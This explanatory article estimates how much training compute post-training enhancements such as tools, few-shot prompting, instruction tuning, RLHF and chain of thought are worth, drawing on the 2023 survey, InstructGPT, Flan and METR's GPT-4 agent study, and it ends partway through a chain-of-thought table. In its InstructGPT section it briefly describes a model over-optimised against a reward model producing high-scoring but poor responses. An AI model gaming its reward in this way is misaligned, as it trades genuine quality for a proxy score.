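# How much training compute specific post-training enhancements are worth: the measured estimates and the evidence behind them

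## How an improvement is converted into training compute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large general corpus of web pages, books and code. The result is called a base model. A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a pretrained model's performance without pretraining a new one. Some enhancements train the model further, on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Others change how the model is used without changing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for example by improving the prompt, giving the model access to a search engine, or collecting fifty answers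 and submitting the most common one.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Two OpenAI models suggest how much these methods can add. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, the standard measure of a base model's error in predicting text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't capture such gains because it measures the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's loss figures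 as evidence that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Mowshowitz also notes that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A gap of 22 points on an index is hard to interpret. Ten points on a mathematics test don't represent the same improvement as ten points on a general-knowledge quiz, and some benchmarks report prediction error instead of accuracy. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements of every kind into training compute. They asked how much more pretraining compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

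### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For standard language models a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4. The formula ignores attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounted for less than 10% of the total compute in models of the time.

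GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about ten years to do that many.

Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the same formula to recent open models. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well over twice as much as GPT-3. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. For Trinity Large, that is 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters.

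The compute used in further training can be calculated the same way. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired output, it is 6 × parameters × tokens in the examples × passes over them. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model first has to write the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts it at 8 operations per parameter for each token the model writes, or 10 if a second, frozen copy of the model also processes the answers.

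### The compute-equivalent gain

Within one family of models, more training compute generally produces a higher score, and the scaling curve shows how much higher. Researchers usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase, and often treat the curve as a straight line over a limited range. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a better technique as shifting this curve to the left, so that models that use the technique reach each level of capability with less compute.

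Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as the size of that shift, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C that also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which an unenhanced model would match the enhanced one.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means the developer would have needed five times the training compute to do as well without the enhancement. A gain of 1 means no improvement.

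The ratio includes only pretraining compute. It excludes the compute a developer spends once to add the enhancement (the one-time cost) and any extra compute used each time the model answers (the inference cost). Excluding the one-time cost hardly matters when that cost is small. If it equals 1% of pretraining compute, adding it to the denominator lowers a gain of 5 to 4.95. If a developer spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the same correction would lower a gain of 5 to 2.5.

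The definition also assumes compute-optimal training, meaning that the developer split the compute between model size and data to get the best performance. Many older models were not trained this way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, should be trained on 4.3 trillion tokens by one method and 12 trillion by another, but GPT-3 was trained on only 0.3 trillion. A smaller model trained on more text could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so a ratio with GPT-3's full 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP as the numerator tends to be too high.

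The gain can also vary with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute. The paper studies changes to pretraining and defines the gain in the other direction, as how many times less compute the new method needs to match the old method's performance at compute C. The two definitions give the same number if the methods' curves of performance against compute are parallel, but otherwise the gain depends on where it is measured. The paper reports that the gain from replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one.

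*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), by the lead author of the 2023 survey, uses invented numbers to show how the gain from better algorithms can depend on the scale of the model. In its example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the gain at the 2026 scale is about 3. If the 2026 algorithms, run at the 2025 scale, match what the old ones would do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at that scale is 2.5. Both figures are correct, so a quoted gain is incomplete without the scale of the model. The 2023 survey used the scale in each source paper and did not extrapolate to larger models.

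### Two ways to estimate it

The cleanest approach is a controlled experiment in which researchers train models with and without the technique, change nothing else, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Researchers have done this at small scale for changes to pretraining. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* used a version of GPT-2 cut down to about 165 million parameters, and a gain of 2 there means reaching the same loss with half the compute. The 2023 survey had no such experiments to draw on and instead applied two methods to scores that other researchers had published.

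In a **pair comparison**, researchers find a smaller model with the enhancement that beats a larger model without it. The larger model must have used more training compute, and ideally the two share an architecture and a training method. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain, because the larger model would have needed even more compute to match the enhanced one. If the smaller model falls just short, the ratio is still a rough point estimate. Some of the estimates marked "~" in the survey's table come from such cases, while ">" marks a lower bound.

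The conversion is often simple division. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on the same 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of two models' training compute is the ratio of their sizes. If an enhanced 6.7-billion-parameter model beats the 175-billion-parameter one, the enhancement is worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The same method works for Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, but the only ratios available are about 8, 9 and 67. Comparing pairs of PaLM models would therefore miss an enhancement worth a factor of 7 at every scale, and would show one worth a factor of 60 only as "more than 9". Figures such as 9, 26 and 67 recur in this literature because they are the size ratios between the models that companies happened to train.

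The term "lower bound" is also slightly too strong. It holds if the larger model used its compute well. If it did not, as with GPT-3, the true gain can be smaller than the bound. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for PaLM, saying that their estimate for step-by-step reasoning is too high because the 540-billion-parameter model was trained on too little data for its size.

**Inverting a scaling curve** avoids the dependence on which model sizes are available. This method fits a curve to the scores of unenhanced models and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score. Suppose that a family of models gains 15 points on a test with every tenfold increase in compute, and that an enhancement lifts a model trained with 10²³ FLOP from 40 to 50. An unenhanced model would need 10^(10/15) ≈ 4.6 times the compute to score 50, so the gain is about 4.6. With pair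 comparison, the result would depend on which larger model was available. A model with 2.5 times the compute would score about 46, giving a gain above 2.5, while one with ten times the compute would score 55 and give no lower bound.

Because the points are in an exponent, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the improvement or in the slope of the curve. An improvement of 20 points in the same example would be worth about 21.5 times the training compute, and so would the original 10 points if the curve were half as steep. The survey's stated rule was to fit a curve only with unenhanced models at three or more scales, but some of its estimates use only two. Later work has kept the method. Epoch AI's 2025 *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first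 reasoning model.

### The 2023 survey

Most of the figures in circulation go back to Davidson and colleagues, a group from the funder Open Philanthropy, UC Berkeley, Epoch AI and a Spanish-language institute for the study of global catastrophic risks. They sorted enhancements into five categories:

- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser
- prompting, which changes only the text that the model receives
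- scaffolding, meaning programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it
- solution choice, which generates several candidate answers and picks among them
- data, meaning more or better material for fine-tuning

For each enhancement, they took the data from a single paper. On each benchmark, they looked for every pair of models that met the conditions and normally kept the pair with the highest gain. But where a paper offered several unenhanced baselines, they compared against the best one, and they excluded pairs in which the smaller model had enhancements besides the one under study. They also excluded tests graded by a language model and tests of fairness or safety. In two of their 13 estimates, the models came from different families, which adds noise.

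If an enhancement has one true gain on a benchmark, every valid pair gives a lower bound on that gain, so keeping the highest pair keeps the most informative bound. If the gain varies with model size, however, the rule selects the size with the largest gain. The choice of benchmarks is probably a bigger concern, because researchers who propose a technique have a reason to compare it with larger models on the tests where it does well, and the survey could only use published comparisons. Davidson and colleagues list this among their limitations.

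The survey found that most of the enhancements improve performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Their one-time cost is typically below 1% of the cost of pretraining. Epoch AI's own summary of the survey gives the typical gain as equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute "for relevant benchmarks", meaning tasks the technique would be expected to help with. The table gives the main estimates, with an inference cost of 1 meaning no change.

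| Type | Enhancement | Gain, by task | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: calculator, search engine and other tools | >20 on facts, mathematics and dates | ~0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | WebGPT: web browser | >13 on question answering | ~0.01% | 1 |
| Tools | Retrieval of similar text while predicting | >43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | <3.3% | <1.1 |
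| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | >26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding), lower on others | 0 | 5–50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: reasoning written out before the answer | >9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | >10 on HumanEval (programming) | 0 | ~80 |
| Solution choice | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | >26 on one mathematics test | ~0.05% | 200 |
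| Solution choice | Human feedback on each reasoning step for the verifier | ~8 on one mathematics test | ~0.001% | 1 |
| Solution choice | AlphaCode's selection of programs | ~6 on one coding test | ~0.45% | <2 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | ~5 on science tests, >67 on mathematics | ~10% | 1 |
| Data | The same, plus majority voting | >6 on science tests, >2,000 on mathematics | ~10% | >16 to >64 |
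| Data | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | ~10 on a range of tests | ~2.5% | 1 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on self-written, machine-checked puzzles | >22 on coding | ~0.04% | 1 |
| Data | InstructGPT: human demonstrations and preferences | >3,900 on following instructions, >130 on some language tests, none on many | ~0.31% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues found too little data to estimate any gain for two scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel. The other rows are based on models from 2023 or earlier, which companies have since replaced. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single figure and thought the estimates were informative mainly in aggregate. In a later overview of research on AI progress, Epoch AI classifies the survey's range of 5 to 30 times as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says there is still not enough public data on post-training compute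 to work out a reliable trend.

An enhancement's compute gain is specific to the task on which it was measured. Extra pretraining compute tends to raise performance across many tasks, whereas learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. InstructGPT is the extreme case. Its fine-tuning improved instruction-following as much as thousands of times more pretraining compute would have, but it brought no gain on many language tests, so it could not have replaced the larger pretraining run.

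One also can't multiply the rows to get the gain from combining enhancements. Multiplying the figures for solved examples, chain of thought and a verifier gives 26 × 9 × 26, or about 6,000. Davidson and colleagues doubted that such products hold, but found too few studies of combined enhancements to check. The best evidence comes from pretraining, where Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements both separately and together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, while the measured gain from the whole set was 7.9.

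## Instruction tuning and learning from human preferences

A base model has learned to continue text, so it may not do what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story ideas. A web page of writing exercises might well continue that way. Instruction tuning corrects this with supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to write responses that people prefer.

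### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied both methods to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and collected prompts, partly from the contractors and partly from customers who were trying out earlier versions. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to a set of 12,725 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, passing over them 16 times.
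2. For another 33,207 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which gives any response a single score.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,144 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. This step needed no new human labels.

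The rankings in the second step yield a lot of data, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The reward model learns scores whose differences predict which response in a pair the contractor preferred:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a model trained against it for long enough can start producing high-scoring responses that read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model's output probabilities moved away from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. In the final version, OpenAI also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the third step to limit the damage to other abilities.

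None of this took much compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 (0.13% as much) and the final version with reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%). The 2023 survey's estimate is 0.31% rather than 1.6%, apparently because it leaves out the pretraining text used in the third step. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote. If each example filled the model's 2,048-token window, they would total about 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of GPT-3's pretraining data, which would explain most of the difference.

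### Where the figure of 3,900 comes from

Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The two models differ in training compute by a factor of 175/1.3, or about 135, which is the source of the "more than 130" often quoted in discussions of InstructGPT. At equal size, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with examples in 71%.

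Davidson and colleagues arrived at a much larger number by dividing the improvement into two stages. From OpenAI's chart of preferences, they judged that fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size would, and that reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase would. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900. A footnote to the same passage gives the product as 4 × 130 = 520, with no explanation of the difference.

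A GPT-3 with 3,900 times the training compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter version, trained on the same 300 billion tokens, would have about 5 trillion parameters, 29 times as many as the largest model OpenAI tested. The factor of 30 for demonstrations is roughly the size ratio between the 175- and 6-billion-parameter models, so it presumably describes their effect on the 6-billion-parameter model. Multiplying it by 130 assumes that demonstrations are worth just as much at 175 billion parameters, which the data can't confirm because the experiment included no larger untuned model for comparison. By the same reading of the chart, a good prompt alone was worth a factor of more than 130. Including that stage would bring the total to about 500,000, which seems implausible. The directly measured bound of 130 is safer to quote.

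Even that bound rests on an unusual metric. It measures contractors' preferences, and reinforcement learning had already trained the model to score well on a reward model that imitated their judgment. Davidson and colleagues concede that this makes the metric "overly optimistic". Ouyang and colleagues tested the model on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, and they found similar preferences among a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of particular raters. But the training and test prompts were still the same kinds of request, and both groups of contractors were hired through the same vendors.

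The kind of request used in training matters a great deal. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model in 78% of comparisons. Classification and question answering, which dominate academic datasets, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

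On standard benchmarks the advantage mostly disappears. The table gives scores without examples in the prompt, on scales where higher is better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a passage) | 52.7 | 56.3 | 66.8 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 32.1 | 42.6 | 41.6 |
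| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 52.0 | 64.3 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 30.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

On DROP, the largest InstructGPT scored below the smallest untuned GPT-3, so tuning was equivalent to dividing training compute by more than 130 on that benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". The losses were larger without the added pretraining text, when the SQuADv2 score was 43.7.

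Besides instruction-following, the survey lists three benchmarks on which the gain exceeds 130: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and two summarization tests. The evidence for these three is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's results for the two summarization tests are identical to three decimal places for every model. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the results can support the gain on at most one of the two tests. On TruthfulQA, the small InstructGPT gave true answers to 29.7% of questions and the large GPT-3 to 28.4%, but the small GPT-3 scored 31.2% without any tuning. Tuning did help the small model on the stricter measure, which counts only answers that are both true and informative. Its score rose from 19.3% to 28.5%, compared with 25.1% for the large GPT-3.

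### Flan and tests of knowledge and reasoning

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google studied instruction tuning without human preferences. They wrote about ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture, calling the result FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets by task type and trained a separate model for each test, leaving out the whole group being tested. Fine-tuning used about 246 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining corpus.

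FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Instructions added little when the task was simply to complete a sentence, as in pretraining, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. Instruction tuning lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on tasks they had not been tuned on. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity.

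That explanation did not hold up well. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes an expanded version with 1,836 tasks, which mixes prompts with and without solved examples and includes some step-by-step reasoning. It also worked on small models. The same 3-billion-parameter model, Google's T5, was fine-tuned on each collection and tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. With examples in the prompt, it scored 34.8% after training on the old collection and 52.4% after training on the new one. The second score also beat the 47.1% scored by OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model 58 times its size. The comparison with OPT-IML doesn't measure the gain from instruction tuning, because both models were tuned and their base models differed. The choice of tuning data clearly matters, which a single figure for "instruction tuning" doesn't show.

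*Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) provides a better basis for an estimate, with scores for Google's PaLM before and after Flan tuning at all three sizes. The table shows the scores and, in brackets, the gain from the scaling-curve method, using a straight line between neighboring untuned models. BBH is a set of 23 difficult tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters. "With reasoning" means that the prompt asked for a chain of thought before the answer. Neither benchmark was part of the Flan training data.

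| PaLM size | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning | BBH, direct answer | BBH, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 24.3 → 49.3 (5.3) | 24.1 → 41.3 (4.1) | 30.8 → 36.4 (5.7) | 30.1 → 31.1 (1.2) |
| 62 billion | 55.1 → 59.6 (1.8) | 49.0 → 56.9 (3.4) | 37.4 → 47.5 (6.5) | 43.0 → 44.9 (1.2) |
| 540 billion | 71.3 → 73.5 (1.3) | 62.9 → 70.9 (3.5) | 49.1 → 57.9 (5.1) | 63.7 → 66.3 (1.3) |

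These estimates are rough because each is based on only two untuned models, and the bottom row extends the line beyond the largest one. The 8-billion-parameter model scored near chance on MMLU, which has four options per question, so the curve is unlikely to be straight there. Still, the estimates are far below 130, let alone 3,900. For direct answers on MMLU, the gain shrinks as model size increases. On BBH, it is around 6 for direct answers and close to 1 when both models reason first, so a different prompt could also provide most of the gain from tuning on those tasks.

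The same tuning looks far more valuable on T5. Untuned T5 models of every size up to 11 billion parameters score between 25% and 27% on MMLU, which is about what guessing gives. A tuned version with 80 million parameters scored 28.7%, beating an untuned one about 140 times larger. Under pair comparison, that is a compute gain of more than 130 times, though both models scored close to chance.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

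Answering exam questions is a narrow use of a model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measured how much post-training helps a model act as an agent, using tools to work through a task in many steps. It had access to the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI did not offer to the public, and to two released versions. Newer models have long since replaced all three, but experiments that run the same agent on both a leading company's base model and its finished product are still rare.

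METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some were computer work, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service or fine-tuning an image classifier. Others were hard science questions, estimation problems and research questions that needed web browsing. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight. The simplest agent could run commands and Python code. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, well beyond the point where success rates leveled off.

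With this simple agent, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30±6%. METR then tried to raise the success rate by improving the prompts, adding tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and training a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of individual actions. The reward model let the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the best. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38±6%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve much on a model already competently tuned for agent work, although it expected "substantial headroom to remain".

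METR describes the gain from OpenAI's post-training as comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent. This comparison supports only a weak estimate of how much compute the post-training was worth. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, which would make the post-training worth a factor of about ten, but OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been through post-training, so the difference between the two models isn't due purely to pretraining. In addition, METR measured that difference with its full agent and the post-training gain with its simplest one. METR had only one untuned model, and a proper estimate would need several of different sizes.

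The baseline was also weak. METR's staff spent only a day or two prompting the base model, which received a few demonstrations of how an agent behaves, and they thought better results were probably possible. Task selection may have increased the measured gain further, because METR kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. However, METR developed its methods mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have overstated the gap between the two models. METR expressed the post-training gain in a unit based on that gap, so overstating the gap would make the gain look smaller.

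### New ability or easier access to old ability

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by contrast, found that RLHF raised the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams only from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions, rising ten points on the quantitative part of the GRE and falling five on SAT mathematics. OpenAI concluded that post-training doesn't substantially change what the base model can do. A multiple-choice exam requires one letter per question, while an agent has to issue dozens of well-formed commands and keep to its goal. One would therefore expect a gain of 0.3 points on exams and 25 on agent tasks if tuning mostly makes existing ability usable, but one would also expect it if OpenAI had taught the model new skills for agent work and none for exams.

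The first view, which researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which style and format to use. Supporters point out that about a thousand examples can be enough to turn a base model into a passable assistant, that adjusting under 1% of the parameters is often enough, and that a careful prompt sometimes works without further training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of post-training, which should not happen if the model already had the ability after pretraining.

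In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides are addressing different questions because nobody had defined the terms. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's parameters. The program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a set of parameter changes, all counted in bits. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of the necessary information. No one can compute the minimum length, so they looked for short programs that reach the score, which gives an upper limit on that minimum.

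They tested three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction-following. Some programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. They also compared stages of training in two of the models. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level.

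By this measure, post-training added something to the parameters that a prompt of a few kilobytes could not supply, but the addition was small compared with what pretraining had provided. The measure doesn't show how hard the addition is to find, because it counts the length of the finished program and ignores the data and compute used to find it.

If tuning mainly gives access to existing ability, a base model should catch up with its tuned version when it has a better prompt and more attempts. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, tuning raised the score of Llama 3's 3-billion-parameter version from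 29.0% to 67.2% and that of its 70-billion-parameter version from 52.6% to 59.8%. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 barely changed, from 93.8% to 94.2%. On grade-school problems with eight solved examples in the prompt, most of the medium and large base models scored higher than their tuned versions. Six of the eight base models with published scores on a test of medical calculations also did better than their tuned versions.

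The shrinking gain agrees with the MMLU scores of Flan-tuned PaLM, but the comparison that found it sampled the two kinds of model differently. The base models used a method that starts from several different likely first words, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. Twenty attempts also show what a model can reach, while a user who asks once cares about what it usually does. The gap between base and tuned models also depended on the grader. The base version of Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another.

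The results of other recent comparisons depend just as much on the task. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two small grammar tests. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a task that resembles ordinary text. The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" before a number that they had to work out. Yet the base models still gave the correct number even after the wrong verb, so they could do the arithmetic but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb.

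*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests knowledge of real-world statistics on 94 tasks. Scores were poor throughout, but in every model family the tuned model did at least as well overall as its base model, and on a number of tasks the score rose from zero. Those zeros make it hard to estimate how much compute the tuning is worth. If a base model scores zero because its answers are in the wrong form, the tuned model's score reflects both its knowledge and its ability to answer in the right form, and comparing the two scores cannot separate them.

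The clearest recent case of a loss is in programming. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of two families of coding models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. On a benchmark where the model fills in a missing piece of a program, the base versions did better at every size. On other tests, the difference between base and tuned versions faded as DeepSeek-Coder models grew but persisted in Qwen2.5-Coder, so using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent the loss.

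## Worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning

Unlike instruction tuning, which changes a model's parameters, prompting techniques change only the text the model receives. They therefore require no up-front compute, but each answer takes more compute to generate.

### Solved examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. For translation, each example is an English sentence with its French version, and the prompt ends with a new English sentence. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

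Davidson and colleagues applied pair comparison to OpenAI's charts. On PhysicalQA (everyday physics), the 6.7-billion-parameter model with many examples beat the 13-billion-parameter model with one. On CoQA (questions in a conversation), the smaller model with many examples beat the 13-billion-parameter model with none. Both results give a gain of 13/6.7, or about 2. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter model without any, so the gain is more than 26.

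These figures have different baselines, because the larger model was given an example in the PhysicalQA comparison but not in the others. On SuperGLUE, the smaller model needed only one example to outscore the larger one. That suggests much of the 26 comes from showing the model what form the answer should take. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, calls zero-shot tests "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person might not know what format to use.

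### Why writing out the steps helps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the intermediate steps to each solved example in the prompt. One of their test problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with worked steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. A later version of the technique replaces the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step."

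Writing out steps is usually thought to help because it allows more serial computation, in which each operation uses the result of the one before. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers that run in sequence, so if it has to answer immediately, a chain of operations can be at most 96 layers long. But each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so a result reached at the last layer of one pass can enter the next at the first layer. Fifty tokens of reasoning therefore allow a chain of roughly 4,800 layers.

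Step-by-step reasoning helps only if the text contains the intermediate results. Wei and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. The model solved 6.5% of the problems with direct answers and 14.3% with written steps. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found no gain from dots on eight other tests. Dots give the model more parallel computation, but they can't carry a result from one pass to the next.

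### Where the factors of 9 and 67 come from

Google trained all three PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with written steps, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without them. Writing out steps was therefore worth at least 540/62, or about 9, times as much training compute. The factor of 67 comes from a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name ("Amy Brown" becomes "yn"). On that task, the 8-billion-parameter model scored over 18% with steps, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without them.

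The gains in the table are instead estimated by inverting a scaling curve, which is a straight line through the direct-answer scores of the two larger models. Wei and colleagues published those scores for ten arithmetic and commonsense tests.

| Test | PaLM 62B, direct | PaLM 62B, with steps | PaLM 540B, direct | Gain at 62B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (is a sentence plausible?) | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 | ~250 |
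| GSM8K (word problems) | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | ~200 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 10 |
| Date (working out a date) | 29.8 | 44.7 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 2.9 |
| SayCan (planning a robot's actions) | 65.8 | 70.0 | 80.8 | 1.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 1.7 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 65.4 | 68.1 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
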